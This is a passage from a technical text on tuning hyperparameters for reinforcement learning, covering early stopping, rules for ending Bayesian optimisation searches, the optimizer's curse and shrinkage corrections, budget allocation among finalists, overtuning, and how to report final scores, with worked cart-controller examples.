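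Early stopping can remove bad settings fairly reliably, but it often chooses among good ones by luck. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tuned many combinations of algorithm and dataset with 200 settings each. In 92 percent of the combinations, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. If both are normally distributed, comparing two of these good settings with one training run each ranks them wrongly a quarter of the time.

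The same study found that most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials. Someone with enough compute for that many full runs gains little from the extra settings that early stopping would let them try.

*ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison at an equal budget. It tuned three reinforcement learning algorithms on up to 21 environments, with a budget of 32 full training runs per search and three seeds per setting. It ran SMAC, a Bayesian optimiser, with and without Hyperband's early stopping, and compared it with random search and population-based training, which changes the settings of several policies while they train.

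Both versions of SMAC had the best average results, mainly because they did better on one of the three algorithms. On another algorithm, the four methods did not clearly differ. Early stopping therefore had no clear effect on the final return, though with only five searches per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Becktepe and colleagues suggest that tuning is difficult because very similar settings can lead to very different returns. Their co-author Eimer describes these tuning methods as "too close to random search" in the talk *RL Algorithms Are Misbehaved Black Boxes*.

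Chen and colleagues found larger differences when they tuned reinforcement learning for language models, giving each search 48 hours. The table compares test accuracy, in percent, after random search, which ran every trial in full, and after BOHB, which stops trials early.

| Task | Qwen-2.5 7B, random search | Qwen-2.5 7B, BOHB | Llama-3.1 8B, random search | Llama-3.1 8B, BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
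| School mathematics | 84.99 | 81.65 | 78.39 | 86.66 |
| Competition mathematics | 66.93 | 70.29 | 30.97 | 48.62 |
| Science questions | 89.40 | 91.00 | 85.60 | 85.80 |
| General knowledge | 68.98 | 69.58 | 64.23 | 66.08 |

BOHB did better than random search in seven of the eight comparisons, but the exception shows that more trials don't guarantee a better policy. On school mathematics with the Qwen model, a trial took 2.2 hours on average with BOHB and 8.8 hours with random search, so BOHB could try about 22 settings instead of five. BOHB still ended 3.3 points lower than random search, and below the 83.47 percent that the software's recommended settings achieved.

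Chen and colleagues also tested early stopping on its own within their method. Their rules end a trial if, for five training steps in a row, its reward falls by more than 10 percent, its reward stays at zero, or the model drifts rapidly from the original. In 48 hours, the search reached 88.17 percent accuracy on school mathematics with these rules and 86.35 percent without them. The rules check for signs of failure instead of comparing trials with one another, so a trial that improves slowly but steadily can continue. The 1.8-point gain comes from one model and one task, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated searches.

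*Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to tune one parameter in reinforcement learning for image generators and robot policies. The search used about half the training needed to run every candidate to completion, and the settings it chose matched or beat a standard reference in most tasks. It missed the best setting on one robot task.

The score used to eliminate trials can also change the final result. When Guan and colleagues ranked trials by training loss instead of validation loss, final accuracy on one image dataset rose by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on how they set up the search. In reinforcement learning, choosing a score is harder because the latest policy may be much worse than an earlier one from the same run.

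Echevarrieta and colleagues compared two ways of judging runs when they applied successive halving to their 30 runs per environment. They scored the policy that the search rated best by its return, scaled so that 0 was the worst return seen and 1 was the best available. On one walking task, the median score was below 0.75 when they judged runs by returns from training episodes, and close to 1 when they used separate evaluation episodes. They limited these evaluations to about 20 percent of the compute used for training. With the same total compute, this leaves less for trying settings, but in one environment, using less for evaluation led the search to keep more poor runs and lose track of the best policy.

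## When should the whole search end?

A tuner doesn't have to fix the number of trials before the search starts. Software usually offers simple stopping rules. The Bayesian optimisation package described in *mlr3mbo* (2026) can stop after a certain number of evaluations, at a time limit, or when the latest evaluation brought too little improvement. These rules use little of the information gathered during the search. With a surrogate, the tuner can stop when the incumbent is probably close to the best possible setting, or when the next trial isn't worth the resources it would use.

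### Stopping when the incumbent is probably near the optimum

Scores are only estimates, so there is little point in optimising them beyond their own accuracy. Suppose that every setting's score differs from its true value by at most $e$, and that the incumbent's score is within $r$ of the highest score any setting could get. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, show that the incumbent's true value is then within $r + 2e$ of the optimum. Once $r$ is smaller than $e$, further search can remove only a minor part of this possible loss. They therefore end the search when

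$$\max_{\theta} U(\theta) \;-\; \max_{\theta \text{ tried}} L(\theta) \;<\; \text{standard error of the incumbent's score}.$$

$U$ and $L$ are the surrogate's upper and lower confidence limits, that is, its prediction plus and minus a multiple of its uncertainty. The left side is a cautious estimate of $r$. For a trial of $m$ independent episodes, the right side is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, uses a probability instead. The search ends when

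$$P\big(v(\theta^*) - v(\hat\theta) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the incumbent, $\varepsilon$ the loss the user can accept and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of a greater loss. To estimate the probability, the algorithm draws random functions from the surrogate, finds the maximum of each, and counts how often the incumbent is within $\varepsilon$ of it. It starts with 64 draws and adds more until a confidence interval shows whether the probability is above or below the required level.

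### Stopping when the next trial is not worth its price

Neither of these rules considers what another trial costs. Xie, Terenin and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, minimise the expected sum of simple regret and the cost of all trials. If $c(\theta)$ is the cost of testing setting $\theta$, their rule ends the search when

$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta) \le c(\theta) \quad \text{for every untried setting } \theta,$$

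where EI is the expected improvement.

The rule comes from a 1979 problem by Weitzman about boxes that contain unknown prizes and cost money to open. Each box has a fair value, which is the prize in hand at which opening the box would be exactly worth its cost. If the boxes are independent, the best strategy is to open them in descending order of fair value and stop when the prize in hand is at least as good as every remaining fair value. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) turned the fair value into an acquisition function. In tuning, the strategy may not be optimal because the settings are not independent, as one score changes the predictions for others.

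A weaker guarantee still holds. If the surrogate is right and the search chooses settings by fair value or by expected improvement per unit of cost, the rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first trial, because each later trial's expected improvement is at least its cost.

Episodes and scores need a common unit. A tuner who would run 1,000 more episodes only for a gain of at least 50 points is treating each episode as a loss of 0.05 points, so a trial of 20 episodes counts as a loss of 1 point. If a gain of 10 points would be enough, the trial counts as a loss of 0.2 points.

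### The rules applied to the cart

Suppose every trial runs the cart on the same 20 random seeds, so repeating a trial returns exactly the same average. The incumbent, A, averages 80 points. Three settings remain, and the surrogate's predictions for them are independent.

| Untried setting | Predicted average | Upper limit (two standard deviations) | Chance of beating A by more than 5 points | Expected improvement |
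|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 76 ± 4 | 84 | 1.2% | 0.33 points |
| C | 70 ± 10 | 90 | 6.7% | 0.83 points |
| D | 60 ± 10 | 80 | 0.6% | 0.08 points |

The gap between the highest upper limit and A's score is 10 points. This exceeds the standard error of A's average, which is 4.5 points with 20 points of noise per episode, so the confidence-gap rule continues the search. Wilson's rule also continues it if $\varepsilon$ is 5 points and $\delta$ is 5 percent, because the chance that none of the three beats A by more than 5 points is 92 percent, below the required 95 percent. But if a trial needs an expected improvement of at least 1 point to be worth running, the price rule stops the search, because even C's expected improvement is smaller than that.

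Suppose the tuner tests C anyway and C scores 68. The gap falls to 4 points and the probability rises to 98 percent, so both near-optimum rules end the search. If an expected gain of just over 0.2 points is enough to justify a trial, however, the price rule continues, because B is still worth testing.

The threshold of 4.5 points may be too high here, because settings that share the seeds also share part of the error. If that part accounts for 80 percent of the noise variance, the relevant error is 2 points, and the confidence-gap rule would lead to testing B as well.

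### How well the rules work for complete trials

Makarova and colleagues tuned two kinds of tree-based model on 19 small datasets, with up to 200 trials per search. Their stopping rule saved 32 percent of the time for one kind of model and 14 percent for the other, and raised the test error by less than half a percent of its value. Stopping after ten trials without a new best score saved 84 percent of the time, but the error rose by 3 and 5 percent. A few searches had a lower test error when they stopped early, because the later trials had overfitted the validation data.

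Wilson ran 100 searches on each of several types of random function, using a surrogate with the correct parameters. The goal was to come within 0.1 of the optimum in at least 95 percent of searches. The table gives the median number of evaluations at the higher of two noise levels.

| Parameters | Best fixed number, chosen with hindsight | Wilson's rule | Confidence-gap rule | Maximum allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
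| 2 | 22 | 23 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 | 94 | 86 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 227 | 235 | 512 | 512 |

Wilson's rule met the goal each time with about as many evaluations as the best fixed number, which a tuner could not have known beforehand. The confidence-gap rule usually failed to stop, partly because it can count the incumbent's own uncertainty as regret. If A is predicted at 80 ± 5 and no other setting could plausibly reach 70, the gap is 20 points although A is almost certainly the best setting. In this test, the gap had to fall below a fixed cutoff of an eighth of the tolerance. Makarova and colleagues' threshold rises with the noise, so their complete rule might have done better.

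For problems with many local optima, *Local Entropy Search over Descent Sequences for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies Wilson's rule to a more modest goal. The search ends when the incumbent is probably close to the best value that a local search from the user's starting point could reach.

A mathematical bound on regret can replace the simulation. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, derive one for GP-UCB, which picks settings by their optimistic estimates. The older bound on the regret of the setting $\theta_t$ chosen in round $t$ is

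$$2\sqrt{\beta_t}\;s(\theta_t) + \frac{1}{t^2},$$

where $s$ is the surrogate's uncertainty and $\beta_t$ determines how optimistic the estimates are. The new bound replaces one of the two factors $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ with a smaller number, and the search ends when the bound falls below $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, this saved evaluations with results as good as or better than those of strong competing rules.

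On a noisy problem, the guarantee can still be unattainable. On the cart, the new bound stays above 9 points for all 1,000 episodes, with single-episode trials, a 5 percent risk, and the constants for the parameter range and the function's roughness set to 1.

Xie and colleagues compared combinations of acquisition functions and stopping rules by total regret plus cost. On simulated functions with eight parameters, their rule came close to the best stopping time chosen with hindsight. On six real tuning tasks, their rule combined with the fair-value acquisition function ranked first on three, second on one and third on two. The confidence-gap rule often reached the limit of 200 trials without stopping. When each trial added very little cost, two other rules did slightly better on functions of one parameter.

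### Ending a search with resumable trials

If trials can pause and resume, the tuner chooses after every step whether to advance an old trial, start a new one or end the search. Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimisation, which Swersky, Snoek and Adams introduced in 2014, takes this approach, although the original method had no rule for ending the search. Its surrogate uses a Gaussian process to predict where each learning curve will level off, sharing information between similar settings, and a separate model for each trial to describe how its curve reaches that level.

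Vu and colleagues add a rule for ending the search by applying the price rule to single steps, such as one epoch of training. They maximise the best observed score minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each step. Their rule advances the trial whose next score has the largest expected improvement, and ends the search when that improvement does not exceed $\lambda$. Streeter uses a similar benefit-to-cost ratio to decide when to abandon a single trial.

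The weakness is that the rule looks only one step ahead. Compared with stopping now, advancing trial $i$ and then continuing optimally is worth

$$\mathrm{EI}_i - \lambda + O_i,$$

where $O_i$ is the value of the choices that the next score may open up. $O_i$ is never negative, so whenever the rule continues, continuing is indeed better than stopping. But it stops too early if $O_i$ is larger than $\lambda - \mathrm{EI}_i$ for some trial.

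Two small examples by Vu and colleagues, rescaled here to scores from 0 to 100, show how this happens:

- **A late improvement.** The incumbent has 0 points and a step costs 12.5. The only trial will score 0 at its next step, then either 0 or 100 with equal probability. The next step has no expected improvement, so the rule stops. Taking both steps would gain 50 points on average for a cost of 25.
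- **An informative trial.** The incumbent has 50 points and a step costs 20. One of three trials will score 100 at its next step and the other two will score 0, but the tuner doesn't know which is which. Each has an expected improvement of 16.7 points, so the rule stops. A fourth trial can't beat the incumbent, but its score reveals which of the three will succeed. Running it and then the right trial costs 40 points and gains 50.

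The second case can occur only if the surrogate shares information between settings.

To catch such mistakes, the two-step check calculates

$$(\mathrm{EI}_i - \lambda) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \max_j \mathrm{EI}'_j - \lambda\big)\Big]$$

whenever the simple rule wants to stop. $\mathrm{EI}'_j$ is the expected improvement of trial $j$ after trial $i$ has reported its next score. The second term is therefore the value of being able to take one more step, on any trial, if the new score makes that worthwhile. In the second example, the result is −20 + (50 − 20) = 10 points. If the result is positive for the most promising candidate, the search advances that trial by one step and then decides again. The implementation uses a guaranteed lower limit for the result, so rounding errors can't trigger a step. If the surrogate is right, the check never makes the expected outcome worse. It can miss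 improvements that need three or more steps.

### How often the one-step rule stops too soon

Vu and colleagues calculated the optimal decision exactly for 840 small instances. Each instance started at a point where the one-step rule had stopped a search, and included only three trials with two further steps each. Stopping was optimal in 72.5 percent of these instances, and the loss from stopping was smaller than the penalty for one step in 89.8 percent. An exact version of the two-step check recovered 99.2 percent of the total loss. With two trials and three further steps each, stopping was optimal in only 60.8 percent of instances, and the check recovered 85.5 percent of the loss.

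Premature stops were concentrated where the penalty per step was low. In the three-trial instances, stopping was optimal in 84 percent of cases at the two highest penalties and in 68 percent at the five lower ones. These percentages are upper limits for the full problem, because a small instance leaves out most of the trials and steps that might have justified continuing. With all 32 trials and every remaining step available, a strategy that looked further ahead gained more on average than the penalty for one step whenever that penalty was at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

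These results assume that the surrogate describes the learning curves correctly. On recorded curves, the two-step check brought a significant gain in only two of 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, and a significant loss in three. All three losses were on LCBench, where the surrogate overestimated the value of continuing and 94 percent of the searches that the check prolonged ended worse off. On the other two benchmarks, most prolonged searches also ended worse off, but a few large gains outweighed these losses. A later breakdown suggests that the check helps mainly when learning curves are long.

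The one-step rule also works with FT-PFN, the pretrained curve predictor. The table compares this combination on LCBench with the method of Rakotoarison and colleagues, which uses the same predictor but always runs for 300 steps.

| Cost of a step, in percentage points of accuracy | Average steps before stopping | Accuracy lost compared with 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 117 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 47 | 1.8 points |
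| 1 | 8 | 5.5 points |

Across three benchmarks and two published surrogates, fixed-budget methods always reached higher average scores than the one-step rule but used 39 to 292 more steps. After subtracting a penalty for each step, the one-step rule was significantly better in 40 of 42 comparisons. Some of these wins were inevitable because, at 1 point per step, 300 steps lose 300 points, more than any gain in accuracy could offset. The comparisons with low penalties are more informative, and they showed small differences.

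A fairer comparison is with a method that also decides when to stop. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) ends the search once the score minus costs has fallen too far below its earlier peak, and waits longer if an improvement still looks likely. The one-step rule beat a version of this method that was not pretrained on related tasks in all 21 comparisons, both before and after subtracting costs from the score. But its advantage is more convincing at low costs, because in the 12 comparisons at the four highest costs, each step cost more than in any of the other method's original tests.

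### Misjudged noise and wrong surrogates

If the surrogate assumes too little noise, every rule tends to stop too early. For example, if the cart's noise is 20 points per episode but the surrogate assumes 5, its uncertainty after ten episodes at one setting is 1.6 points when it should be 6.0. The confidence limits are too narrow, the probability of being near the optimum looks too high, and the expected improvement looks too small. A lucky incumbent makes early stopping more likely still, because its inflated score makes other settings look worse.

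Overestimating the noise usually prolongs the search. The price rule can also prolong it when the target is the best observed score, because part of the expected improvement is then the chance of a lucky reading. Suppose all settings are worth exactly 80 points and a trial's average has a standard error of 4.5. If the best score so far is 80, the next trial has an expected improvement of 1.8 points, all of it from noise. At a price of 0.5 points per trial, the search would continue until some setting happened to score about 84. A tuner can avoid this by instead calculating how much another trial should raise the highest predicted mean.

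When Vu and colleagues quadrupled the noise their surrogate assumed, searches on LCBench ran 85 steps longer at the lowest cost per step, and their results after subtracting costs got worse. On another benchmark, the same change improved results for most of the costs tested. The right cost per step therefore depends on how well the surrogate's uncertainty matches the problem.

A surrogate can also be wrong about the shape of the function. On a standard test function with six parameters, a third of Wilson's searches overestimated its smoothness and settled on a local optimum 0.12 worse than the global one, just outside the tolerance of 0.1. Only 67 percent of the searches ever tried a good enough setting, so the stopping rule was not the main cause of the failures. But the rule could not detect the problem, because it evaluated the incumbent with the same inaccurate surrogate. Makarova and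 colleagues found a similar weakness when users set the tolerance. Between 11 and 20 percent of the searches that stopped had a true regret above that tolerance.

Wilson recommends surrogates that assume rougher functions and larger variation, and a large fixed budget in case the rule never stops the search. Xie and colleagues don't let the search stop during the first several trials, while the surrogate's parameters are still changing a lot, and then require the rule to signal a stop several times in a row.

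## How should the final policy be chosen and its score reported?

When the search ends, the tuner usually returns the setting with the highest average score. That score is a poor estimate of how the final policy will perform, because the tuner picked the setting for its high score.

### Why the winning score is too high

The table shows the winner's average score and true value, both relative to the average setting, for the earlier random search with 1,000 episodes. In that search, true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in one episode has a standard deviation of 3.

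| Plan | Winning score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials of 100 episodes | 1.61 | 1.47 | 0.13 |
| 50 trials of 20 episodes | 2.71 | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| 200 trials of 5 episodes | 4.60 | 1.64 | 2.95 |
| 1,000 trials of 1 episode | 10.25 | 1.03 | 9.22 |

On the cart, the last plan returns a controller that looks 68 points better than the average setting but is only about 7 points better.

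Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions based on estimated values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\bar y_i$ be an unbiased estimate of the true value $v_i$, let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\bar y_w - v_w \;\ge\; \bar y_w - v_b \;\ge\; \bar y_b - v_b.$$

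The first step holds because no true value exceeds $v_b$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $\bar y_w$. The right-hand side averages zero, so on average the winner's estimate is either too high or exactly right.

With three equally good options, the average overstatement is 0.85 standard errors, and with ten it is 1.54. It shrinks when the options differ. If the true values of three options are two standard errors apart, the tuner picks the best one 92 percent of the time, and the average overstatement is still 0.21 standard errors. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.05 for this case and corrected it in 2007.

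The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the highest score is an optimistic estimate, but that this doesn't make choosing that setting a mistake. If all trials are equally accurate and nothing else is known about the settings, the one with the highest score is still the best choice.

Using the same random seeds for every setting reduces the bias in the winner's score. If 80 percent of the noise variance is common to all settings, the overstatement with 50 trials of 20 episodes falls from 0.84 to 0.19. But the common noise still shifts the winner's score up or down by about 0.6 in any one search, so the score remains an unreliable forecast.

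### Correcting the score by shrinkage

When true values and noise are both normal, the correction is the shrinkage already used in the selection formula. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the true values, with the other symbols as before. The covariance of $v$ and $\bar y$ is $s^2$, since the noise is independent of $v$, and the variance of $\bar y$ is $s^2 + e^2/m$. For jointly normal quantities, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Therefore

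$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \bar y] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2/m}\,(\bar y - \mu), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[v \mid \bar y] = \frac{s^2\,e^2/m}{s^2 + e^2/m}.$$

With 20 episodes per trial, the slope is 0.69, so a winning score of 2.71 becomes an estimate of 1.87 with a standard deviation of 0.56. With one episode, the slope is 0.1, and a score of 10.25 becomes 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.95.

Ben-Haim objects that such Bayesian corrections require the user to know the distribution of true values. A tuner can estimate it from the search's own scores, as in the pilot for random search. With 50 averages, the estimate of $s^2 + e^2/m$, which is 1.45 here, has a standard error of about 0.29. The estimated slope then usually lies between 0.61 and 0.74, so the winner's estimated true value is between 1.7 and 2.0. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues,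 2026) applies shrinkage to the same bias in A/B tests.

The simple formula suits random search. If an optimiser proposed the settings, the later ones are better on average, so pulling all scores towards one common mean corrects the good ones too much. A surrogate avoids this by pulling each score towards the value it predicts from neighbouring settings.

### Raw score, surrogate or re-evaluation

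The tuner can also reserve some episodes for rerunning the leading settings. *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization* develops such a procedure. It uses the existing scores to screen out clearly inferior settings, then simulates the rest further until it can return the best or nearly the best with a chosen probability. Xu, Nelson and Hong build such a phase into the optimiser itself in *Industrial Strength COMPASS*, after a global and a local search.

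The next table compares the options for 1,000 episodes. The plans with re-evaluation run 50 settings for 16 episodes each, then the best five for another 40 each. The figures for re-evaluation are approximate.

| How the tuner picks the winner | Winner's true value | Score attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw average, 50 trials of 20 episodes | 1.87 | 2.71 |
| Highest average after shrinkage, same trials | 1.87 | 1.87 |
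| Re-evaluation, highest average of the fresh episodes | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Re-evaluation, all episodes combined, then shrinkage | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Shrinkage corrects the score but can't change the winner when all trials have the same length. Re-evaluation also improves the choice, because it concentrates episodes on the few settings that could still win. However, the winner's new score is again too high, by about 0.3, since the tuner picked the highest of five. An unbiased score requires another batch of episodes, run after the choice is final.

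Choosing by a surrogate's prediction can work better than the second row suggests. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) summarises a study of 118 datasets in which Lévesque found that this can improve results on new data. But a surrogate that is too smooth can underestimate a setting on a narrow peak and favour a mediocre one on a broad plateau. Re-evaluation doesn't assume that scores vary smoothly between settings. The two methods work well together, with the surrogate used to shortlist settings and fresh episodes used to choose among them.

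### Dividing the episodes among the finalists

Giving every finalist the same number of episodes is wasteful if one of them is clearly behind. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which two-stage optimisers such as TSSO use during the search, gives more episodes to rivals that are noisy or close to the leader. Let $b$ be the leader, $\sigma_i$ the noise of finalist $i$ in one episode, and $\delta_i$ the gap between its average and the leader's. As Bartz-Beielstein, Friese and colleagues (2011), in *Noisy Optimization with Sequential Parameter Optimization and Optimal Computational Budget Allocation*, state the rule, the numbers of episodes should satisfy

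$$\frac{N_i}{N_j} = \left(\frac{\sigma_i/\delta_i}{\sigma_j/\delta_j}\right)^2 \quad (i, j \ne b), \qquad N_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne b}\frac{N_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The first part is based on the chance of confusing a rival with the leader. If the leader's average is accurate, this chance falls roughly as $\exp(-N_i\delta_i^2/2\sigma_i^2)$, and the rule makes the exponent equal for all rivals. The second part makes one more episode reduce the total risk by the same amount whether the leader or a rival gets it.

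Suppose three controllers for the cart remain and the tuner has 300 episodes for them.

| Finalist | Average | Noise | Gap to leader | Relative share | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | 80 | 20 | – | $20\sqrt{25^2/20^2 + 9^2/30^2} = 25.7$ | 129 |
| B | 76 | 20 | 4 | $(20/4)^2 = 25$ | 126 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 10 | $(30/10)^2 = 9$ | 45 |

If C were no noisier than the others, it would get only 22 episodes.

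The gain in this example is small. If the averages equal the true values and the choice depends only on the new episodes, an even split picks the wrong controller at most 8.1 percent of the time, and the OCBA split at most 7.4 percent. A split of 120, 120 and 60 would be slightly better, at 7.0 percent. Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024) explain in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation* that such rules can miss the best split because they rely on theory about how errors shrink as the budget grows, which can be inaccurate when samples are few. The savings are larger when many candidates are clearly bad. In *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation (OCBA)*, Chen reports the same quality of selection with a tenth of the simulation effort.

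The tuner doesn't know the gaps and noise levels in advance, so it estimates them from several episodes per finalist, applies the formula, runs a few more episodes, and recalculates. If two finalists are almost equal, $\delta$ is close to zero and the rule assigns nearly all the episodes to those two, although the choice between them hardly matters. Moosbauer recommends a time limit for this reason. Another option is to treat every gap as at least as large as the smallest difference that matters.

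### OCBA inside parameter tuners

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues added OCBA to SPOT, a tuner that fits a surrogate model and re-evaluates earlier settings during the search. They tested it on five noisy functions, with 100 evaluations per search and ten searches per method. OCBA significantly improved the result on three functions and worsened it on none, and results were similar at a higher noise level. They call these results first indicators because they tested few functions.

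Moosbauer compared optimisers with and without repeats, including a version of SPOT with OCBA, which performed slightly better only on the functions with 20 parameters. In most of those cases, much of the error of the optimiser without repeats came from returning a worse setting than one it had already tried.

Moosbauer then tested a final phase in which the tuner stops proposing settings and uses OCBA to divide the remaining evaluations among those already tried. The tests used four functions with five parameters and high noise, and reserved the last 100 of each search's 500 evaluations for this phase. This approach did better than the optimiser without repeats on the two easier functions but worse on the two harder ones, where more exploration would have helped.

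The final phase did better in a practical test that tuned XGBoost, a tree-based learning method, on three datasets. Moosbauer ran 20 one-hour searches per method, with the last ten minutes reserved for the final phase when it was used. The average rank on separate test data was 1.62 with the final phase, 2.06 with repeats only during the search, and 2.26 without repeats. Three datasets are too few to show how general the advantage is, but reserving a sixth of the time evidently did no harm in this test.

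### Trials of different lengths

Early stopping leaves trials with different numbers of episodes. Ranking them by raw average then favours the short trials, because their averages are more likely to be extreme. Suppose one cart controller averaged 30 points above the mean in three episodes before the search ran out of time, and another averaged 15 points above it in 50 episodes. If true values have a standard deviation of 6.7 points and the noise in each episode has a standard deviation of 20, shrinkage reduces the first average to 7.5 points above the mean and the second to 12.7. The second controller is the better choice because it has about a 79 percent chance of having the higher true value.

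The stopping rule also biases the scores. For example, if the tuner drops the worse half of many equally good controllers after one episode, the survivors' first scores are on average 16 points too high, so their averages after ten episodes are still 1.6 points too high. The dropped controllers' scores stay 16 points too low on average. Shrinkage needs no further correction for this bias if the stopping rule used only recorded scores, the estimate includes every episode, and the normal model is right.

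Training runs that stopped at different points of the learning curve are not comparable, and longer runs have more checkpoints, so there are more chances for one to score well by luck. If a policy no longer improves and each checkpoint's score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of five checkpoints scores 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 scores 3.7 points too high. The tuner can avoid both problems by training every finalist to full length and evaluating the chosen checkpoints on the same number of fresh episodes.

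### When further search makes the result worse

A new setting can replace the incumbent with a higher score even though it is truly worse. In the example with 20 episodes per trial, if the incumbent scored 2.7 and a new setting scores 2.8, the new one has a 47 percent chance of being worse. Schneider and colleagues call the resulting loss *overtuning*. If $L_t$ is the incumbent's true error after $t$ trials, then

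$$\text{overtuning} = L_t - \min_{u \le t} L_u, \qquad \text{relative overtuning} = \frac{L_t - \min_{u \le t} L_u}{L_1 - \min_{u \le t} L_u}.$$

If the first setting has an error of 20 percent, a later incumbent reaches 15 percent and the final one has 17 percent, the overtuning is 2 percentage points and the relative overtuning is 0.4. A relative overtuning above 1 means the search ended with a setting worse than its first.

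Schneider and colleagues calculated this for the published results of seven large tuning studies. About 60 percent of searches had no overtuning, 70 percent had less than 0.1, and about 10 percent had more than 1. These shares exclude the 38.5 percent of searches that barely improved on the first setting. One study had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15 percent ended worse than they began.

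Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. More data and repeated cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, made overtuning rarer and milder. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely. Ending the search with the confidence-gap rule of Makarova and colleagues made overtuning only slightly less severe.

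For a policy, a fixed data split corresponds roughly to a fixed list of seeds. Changing the split between trials clearly helped when each trial used a single split and one particular accuracy measure, but it slightly increased overtuning across all cases. These results weakly support changing seeds during a search. Lévesque also found that setting data aside for the final choice can make the result worse, because less remains for tuning. But a simulator can generate new episodes, so re-evaluating a policy uses compute but no data.

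If all trials are equally noisy and the normal model holds, running more trials of the same length still improves the winner on average. Overtuning is then bad luck in individual searches, and the usual remedy is to measure the finalists better rather than search less. When some settings are much noisier than others, more search can lower the average result, because the top-ranked trials increasingly come from the noisy settings.

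Recent studies found milder effects. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), regret on the tuning data and on separate test data fell together for all search methods, with only minor gaps after many evaluations. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the best of 30 settings using either validation data or the test data. Choosing on the test data inflated the test score on every benchmark, but often by less than the variation from other sources of randomness. The ranking of models hardly changed when all had the same advantage.

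### Reporting the score

A bias that is equal for all methods does little harm to a comparison, but methods are rarely tuned with equal searches. With 20 episodes per trial in the running example, the winner's score is 0.70 too high after 20 trials and 1.03 too high after 200, so the method with more trials gains 0.33 from luck alone. Fregonara and colleagues likewise consider it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test data with one tuned on validation data.

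The tuner should evaluate the final policy on seeds not used in the search or the choice, and report that average with an interval. For a fixed cart controller, 100 fresh episodes give a standard error of 2 points and a 95 percent interval of about 4 points either way. The tuner should fix the number of episodes beforehand, or use an interval that stays valid under repeated checks, as in sequential testing. Readers also benefit from knowing how many settings the search tried, how long the trials were and how the tuner chose the winner.

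For a trained policy, the right procedure depends on what the score describes. If the user will deploy that particular policy, fresh episodes are enough. If the score is supposed to describe the setting or the learning algorithm, the tuner has to train again with new seeds. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between training runs and 20 between episodes, and the tuner evaluates five new runs for 100 episodes each. The standard error of the overall average is

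$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{5} + \frac{20^2}{500}} = 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give about 1 point, so the interval would be far too narrow. The tuner should instead calculate the interval from the averages of the five runs. With five runs, a 95 percent interval extends 1.24 times the standard deviation of those averages on either side of their mean, compared with 0.47 times for 20 runs.

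Reporting only the best of the five runs would reintroduce selection bias. The best run's policy may well be good enough to deploy, but its score overstates the setting's typical result by about 1.2 between-run standard deviations, or 12 points here.
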